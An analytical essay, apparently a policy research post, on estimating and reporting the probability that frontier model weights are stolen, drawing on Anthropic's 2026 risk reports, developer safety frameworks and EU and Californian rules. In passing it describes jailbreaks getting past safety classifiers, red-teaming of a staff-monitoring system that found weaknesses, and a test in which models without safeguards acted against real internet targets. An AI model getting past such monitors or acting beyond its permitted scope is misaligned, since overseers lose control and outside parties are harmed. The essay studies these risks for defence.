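- With the survey's original figures, 0.4% and 1.25%, the line is 32%, so safeguards appear to be better throughout. This is misleading, because the developer's safeguards can't halve the part of the risk that exists without AI.

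Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different totals and still show the same measure reducing the total most. That is enough for some decisions, but they suggest that setting or enforcing a risk limit may call for more cautious, upper-bound estimates.

### Reporting the total without choosing p

A developer can also publish R_c, R_o and the largest p that keeps the total within its risk limit, without estimating p itself. Readers would then compare that limit on p with their own estimates of theft. In the main example, the developer would report a closed risk of 0.1%, an open risk of 2%, and a total that stays below 0.3% as long as p is below 10.5%. A reader who puts p at 3% would accept the model, and one who puts it at 26% would not. Their disagreement is about the developer's security, and they could then argue about that directly.

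US security agencies have used this approach, called break-even analysis, for terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security relied on it in much of its recent work on major counter-terrorism rules, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). In the method described in the department's 2010 risk lexicon, which IADC Lexicon reproduces, analysts calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a policy is worth its cost. Decision-makers then judge whether the real probability is higher.

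LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied the method to a proposed rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. They didn't know how much the rule would reduce losses from terrorism, so they calculated the reduction needed to justify its cost. With expected losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, the required reduction was 7% to 13%. If the losses were half as large, it doubled to 14% to 26%.

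The largest tolerable p is just as sensitive to its inputs. If R_o could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the largest tolerable p ranges from 22% down to 4%. A developer should publish this range, because publishing only "10.5%" would hide the uncertainty.

A link between p and R_o causes a more serious problem. In the two equally likely cases from before, R_c is 0.1% and the limit is 0.3%. If R_o is 10%, the largest tolerable p is 2%, but the actual p is 20%, ten times too high. If R_o is 1%, the largest tolerable p is 22%, and the actual p is 2%, about a tenth of that. A single figure for the tolerable p would hide this difference from readers, so the developer should report each case separately.

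LaTourrette and Willis warn that break-even analysis shows what a rule needs to achieve but not whether it will. Likewise, the largest tolerable p doesn't show whether the weights are safe enough. A regulator that allows the release has in effect decided that p is below 10.5%, and it should explain its reasons for that judgment.

A developer without a numerical risk limit can still publish the total for several values of p. In the main example, the total is 0.16% if p is 3%, 0.29% if p is 10% and 0.67% if p is 30%.

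## How developers, reviewers and rules treat theft in risk assessments

No frontier developer appears to have published a probability that someone will steal its weights. Developers describe their security qualitatively, usually separately from their estimates of misuse. Anthropic comes closest to combining the two, because its argument that its models add little risk of a biological attack includes a step about theft.

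### Theft in Anthropic's February report

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from all its models together. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), divides the models into two groups. One group, the models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), has basic protection. Anthropic thinks these models would give attackers little help "even if fully accessible to them", so in effect it argues that the open risk, R_o, is low. If that is right, theft of these models would add little risk.

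More capable models are at ASL-3, which adds classifiers and stronger security. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, the first of these, in a trial where people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Every participant made critical mistakes. A thief would also have the model without its safeguards, so the trial is evidence about R_o. But Anthropic did not repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February.

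For ASL-3 models, Anthropic's argument depends on attackers being unable to get past the classifiers for long. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, and it lists eight ways to get them, one of which it redacted. It thinks the most likely is a publicly known jailbreak that works on almost any question. Two others involve theft, either by an attacker who runs a private copy of the model or by someone else who spreads an unguarded version. Anthropic thinks stealing the weights would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". It also thinks a widely available stolen copy is unlikely, partly because the thief would have to spread it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic might be able to shut down a criminal group's paid service, but it couldn't recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

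Anthropic gives a number for jailbreaks but not for theft. It had earlier predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. If the theft probability, p, were 5% a year, a thief would have the weights for an average of about nine days a year, counting years without a theft as zero. This lower average supports ranking jailbreaks first, but in the one year in 20 with a theft, the thief would have the full model for about six months without interruption, which suits a long project much better than scattered days with a jailbreak.

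As of February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months. If jailbreaks have become that rare, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk, so the lack of an estimate for theft matters more.

### Attackers outside the security standard

ASL-3 security is meant to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic places three kinds of attacker out of scope:

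- state programmes that specifically target the company
- around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which could build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, which it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights

A developer can meet this standard and still have a high probability of theft. In the earlier example with three classes of attacker, the probability was 26%, and states accounted for about 85% of it. Saying that theft would be difficult for "most attackers" means counting kinds of attacker without accounting for how hard each will try.

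For this harm, leaving out states is easier to defend than leaving out insiders. Anthropic is concerned here with individuals and small groups, and a state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so the risk from state theft depends on the copy leaking further. But an employee with access to the weights is an individual, and a small group could include or bribe such an employee.

The report treats novel biological weapons, which could be worse than any past pandemic, as a separate risk. The likely attackers are well-funded teams, including secret weapons programmes, and a state with such a programme could also have the hackers to steal a model. Anthropic rated this risk low in February because it judged that Opus 4.6 could not give such teams substantial help. That argument would also apply to a stolen copy, except that Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from the model's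 training data and concedes that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by retraining the model.

### What changed in August

Six months later, Anthropic published its second assessment, the August 2026 *Risk Report*. Three of the four ratings went up, and the fourth stayed the same.

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
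| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic raised the first rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5, which was running without its normal safeguards. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but chose "low"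 as a precaution. It was also less confident about automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models.

The rating for known weapons changed because of a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers blocked nothing for about 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to rate Claude's answers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the conversations it still had. It also revised February's rating to "low". Safety reports rarely correct their predecessors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

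The February estimate of the closed risk, R_c, was too low because Anthropic assumed that a safeguard was working when it wasn't. An estimate of p based on a list of security controls could be wrong in the same way, because a bandwidth limit that had been off for eleven months would still be on the list.

None of these changes concerned theft. The August report lists the same ten weight security controls as February's. They include limits on how fast data can leave, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. Outsiders can see what kinds of protection exist, but not how well each one works or how much of the company it covers.

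Sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers are still out of scope. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop them. According to Faisal, the company also says it is investing heavily to become able to. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this is no longer good enough, because the theft of the company's best model would be extremely bad.

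That model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. Since no customers can use it, almost all the risk of outside misuse comes from theft, and the total is roughly pR_o. Withholding a model makes its safety depend more on security, so an estimate of p would be most useful for Model 2.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent because its computing is spread over more providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers are improving faster than defences. It adds that closing other ways of getting at its models, such as distillation, gives thieves more reason to steal the weights. Better safeguards could therefore raise p. In the main example, if new safeguards halved R_c but raised p from 5% to 8%, the total would rise slightly, from 0.195% to 0.206%.

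None of the four ratings in these reports covers cyberattacks by people who misuse the models, although such attacks are one of the main ways a state might use stolen weights.

### Cloud providers' staff

Claude also runs on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of those companies' staff can access machines that process its weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is supposed to stop corporate espionage, and some of these companies compete with Anthropic. Critics have argued in online discussions that Anthropic fails its own standard if staff with this access count as attackers.

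An Anthropic employee replied that the company did seem to be highly protected against the attackers in scope, including a partner's staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that the decision wasn't theirs and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. They also said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident.

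The disagreement is partly about who is an insider. Under the February definition, a technician with lasting access to a system that processes weights could count as a sophisticated insider and so be out of scope. On the employee's reading, a technician who isn't authorised to access the weights is in scope, and Anthropic has to show that its controls would stop them. Several of the ten controls apply to Anthropic's own devices and accounts, so they may do little against someone who runs the underlying hardware.

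The definition doesn't affect the estimate of p, because a theft counts whoever commits it. In the earlier example, 50 employees with access gave a 4.9% chance of an insider theft. If another 200 people at the hosts each had a one-in-5,000 chance of stealing the weights, the total would be 8.6%, even if the definition put those people out of scope.

Outsiders will also find it harder to settle such disputes in future, because Anthropic's policy no longer lists the controls that ASL-3 requires. The company found the lists in earlier versions too rigid and kept only the general goals.

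### Security levels in developers' frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks set out which protections a model needs once it reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or by stealing the weights. This test covers both misuse and theft but doesn't require a combined estimate.

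The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability and deals with misuse of the service separately.

| Capability | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2 |
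| Helping expert teams make novel weapons | Roughly SL4 | No separate level |
| Helping with cyberattacks | None | SL2 |
| Automating AI research | Roughly SL4 | SL3 for speeding it up, SL4 for full automation |

SL2 should stop a single professional hacker, but not a criminal syndicate or an insider. A developer could follow DeepMind's security recommendation for biological weapons risk and still face a considerable chance that criminals would steal the model and sell access to it.

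Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it commits to itself. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, but recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects but does not commit to reaching SL4. It argues that if one careful company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. That may justify continuing to develop models, but it does not change the probability of theft.

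The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs security controls that meet a matching standard and, before release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI describes the security standard in terms of good practice, without using RAND's levels or stating a tolerable probability of theft.

Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. A delay like this keeps customers from misusing a model, but the weights already exist, and a thief who took them would have the model before customers did.

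Security levels give engineers a target to build towards, which a probability doesn't, but they don't measure the remaining risk. Two companies at SL3 could have very different probabilities of theft if only one is a priority for foreign intelligence services.

### What reviewers can learn from public evidence

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's first report, from February, did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review.

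A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, thezvi reports. Anthropic concedes in the August report that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version.

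The public evidence on Anthropic's weight security has the same problem, because Anthropic withheld the caveats. The test wasn't about theft, so it doesn't show that this security is worse than it looks. But a company has good reasons to redact its weaknesses, and if it does so consistently, the public version will tend to look better than the full one. An outsider estimating p from the public list of controls should therefore choose a somewhat higher figure than the list alone suggests.

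Reviewers without access may also miss strengths in a developer's security, and Anthropic objected to RAND's assessment of its security for this reason. A reviewer with full access could estimate the probability of theft much better than the public can.

### European and Californian rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories commit to enough security to keep the risks from model theft and unauthorised access acceptable, so theft is part of deciding whether a model's total risk is acceptable. A model is exempt from this commitment if an open-weight model is more capable, because a thief could download that model instead.

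Each signatory to the code must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't specify how capable those insiders are, so a company might argue that it can leave out the most privileged ones, as Anthropic does. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, so a company could comply by calling theft "unlikely", even though the code's logic implies something like the formula.

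California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from storing a model as well as from deploying it, so theft seems to be covered. The law does not require developers to give a probability, and they may redact details that would endanger their security.

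The two sets of rules differ most on reporting a theft. The EU code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious security breach, including one in which weights get out. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could steal a leading model and use it secretly for years without the theft meeting that condition.

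The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals from June 2026, would require developers to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. Developers would also have to test their defences against outsiders and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found. With such reports from every developer, the agency could count serious failures as well as thefts and get a better base rate than anyone has now, although it would still miss thefts that developers hadn't detected.

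Anthropic writes in the same document that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen". Yet one ground for the agency to act is that a developer's models pose a significant risk "as deployed". Taken literally, that wording covers R_c but not R_o. The agency could demand documents about security, but a high chance of theft might not be enough for it to restrict a model.

### Whether developers should publish a theft probability

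A company worried about false precision could publish a range for p instead of a single number. The methods in earlier sections give anything from about 3% to 30% a year, so announcing 7% would suggest that the company knows far more than it does. Anthropic already publishes ranges for a harder question, the chance that someone uses a novel biological weapon worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the August report puts the chance that each potential attacker tries to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade.

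With ten potential attackers, multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 20,000 per decade and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 50. These match the lowest and highest totals that thezvi quotes. This 400-fold range is far wider than the range for p, but the estimate was still specific enough for thezvi to argue that several of its inputs were too low.

Verbal ratings contain the same judgement but make it harder to dispute. thezvi complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". One reader might take Anthropic's phrase "very challenging for the majority of attackers" to mean a p of 1%, and another might take it to mean 20%. In the main example, the total is 0.12% for the first reader and 0.48% for the second. The limit is 0.3%, so only the first reader would find the model acceptable, even if both agreed with Anthropic's sentence.

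The August report also shows that Anthropic is willing to use formulas. It breaks the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the harm if it occurs and the share of that harm that is not prevented. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the report's part on chemical and biological weapons is less formal. Theft would fit the three-part structure used for misalignment, and SaferAI has shown that a structured expert study is affordable.

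Publishing p might also help attackers. If three companies announced 5%, 8% and 25%, a spy agency would know which to target first, and a sudden rise could reveal that a company had found a serious weakness. This is a better objection to publishing precise, up-to-date figures for each company than to estimating p at all. A single broad range helps a thief less than the list of ten controls that Anthropic already publishes. Capable states also probably have their own view of how hard it is to steal from each company.

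A company could give the detailed estimate to a reviewer in confidence. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and publish their own review, including whether the redactions were justified. An evaluator could then confirm that p was below the largest value the risk limit allows without revealing p. The evaluator would become another target for attackers, because its files would describe the weaknesses of several developers. Anthropic proposes that evaluators with privileged access should protect that access as carefully as its sensitivity requires.

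The hardest problem is that a developer would be estimating its own risk. A high estimate could alarm customers and investors, and lawyers could quote it after a theft, so the company has a strong incentive to choose a low one. Outsiders would struggle to prove a low estimate wrong. If five developers each claimed 2% a year and were right, there would be a 60% chance of no thefts among them in five years. If the true figure were 10%, there would still be a 7% chance of none, and undetected thefts would make the two cases even harder to tell apart.

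But a company that rates its own risk as "low" has the same incentives, and nobody can check that rating against events. Numbers for smaller steps are easier to check. Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks was specific enough for the company to compare with what happened. Its comparison included the embarrassing fact that fixing private jailbreaks had taken longer than it hoped. The company could also forecast how often a red team will reach the systems that hold the weights, let an outside reviewer watch the test, and then publish the forecast and the result.
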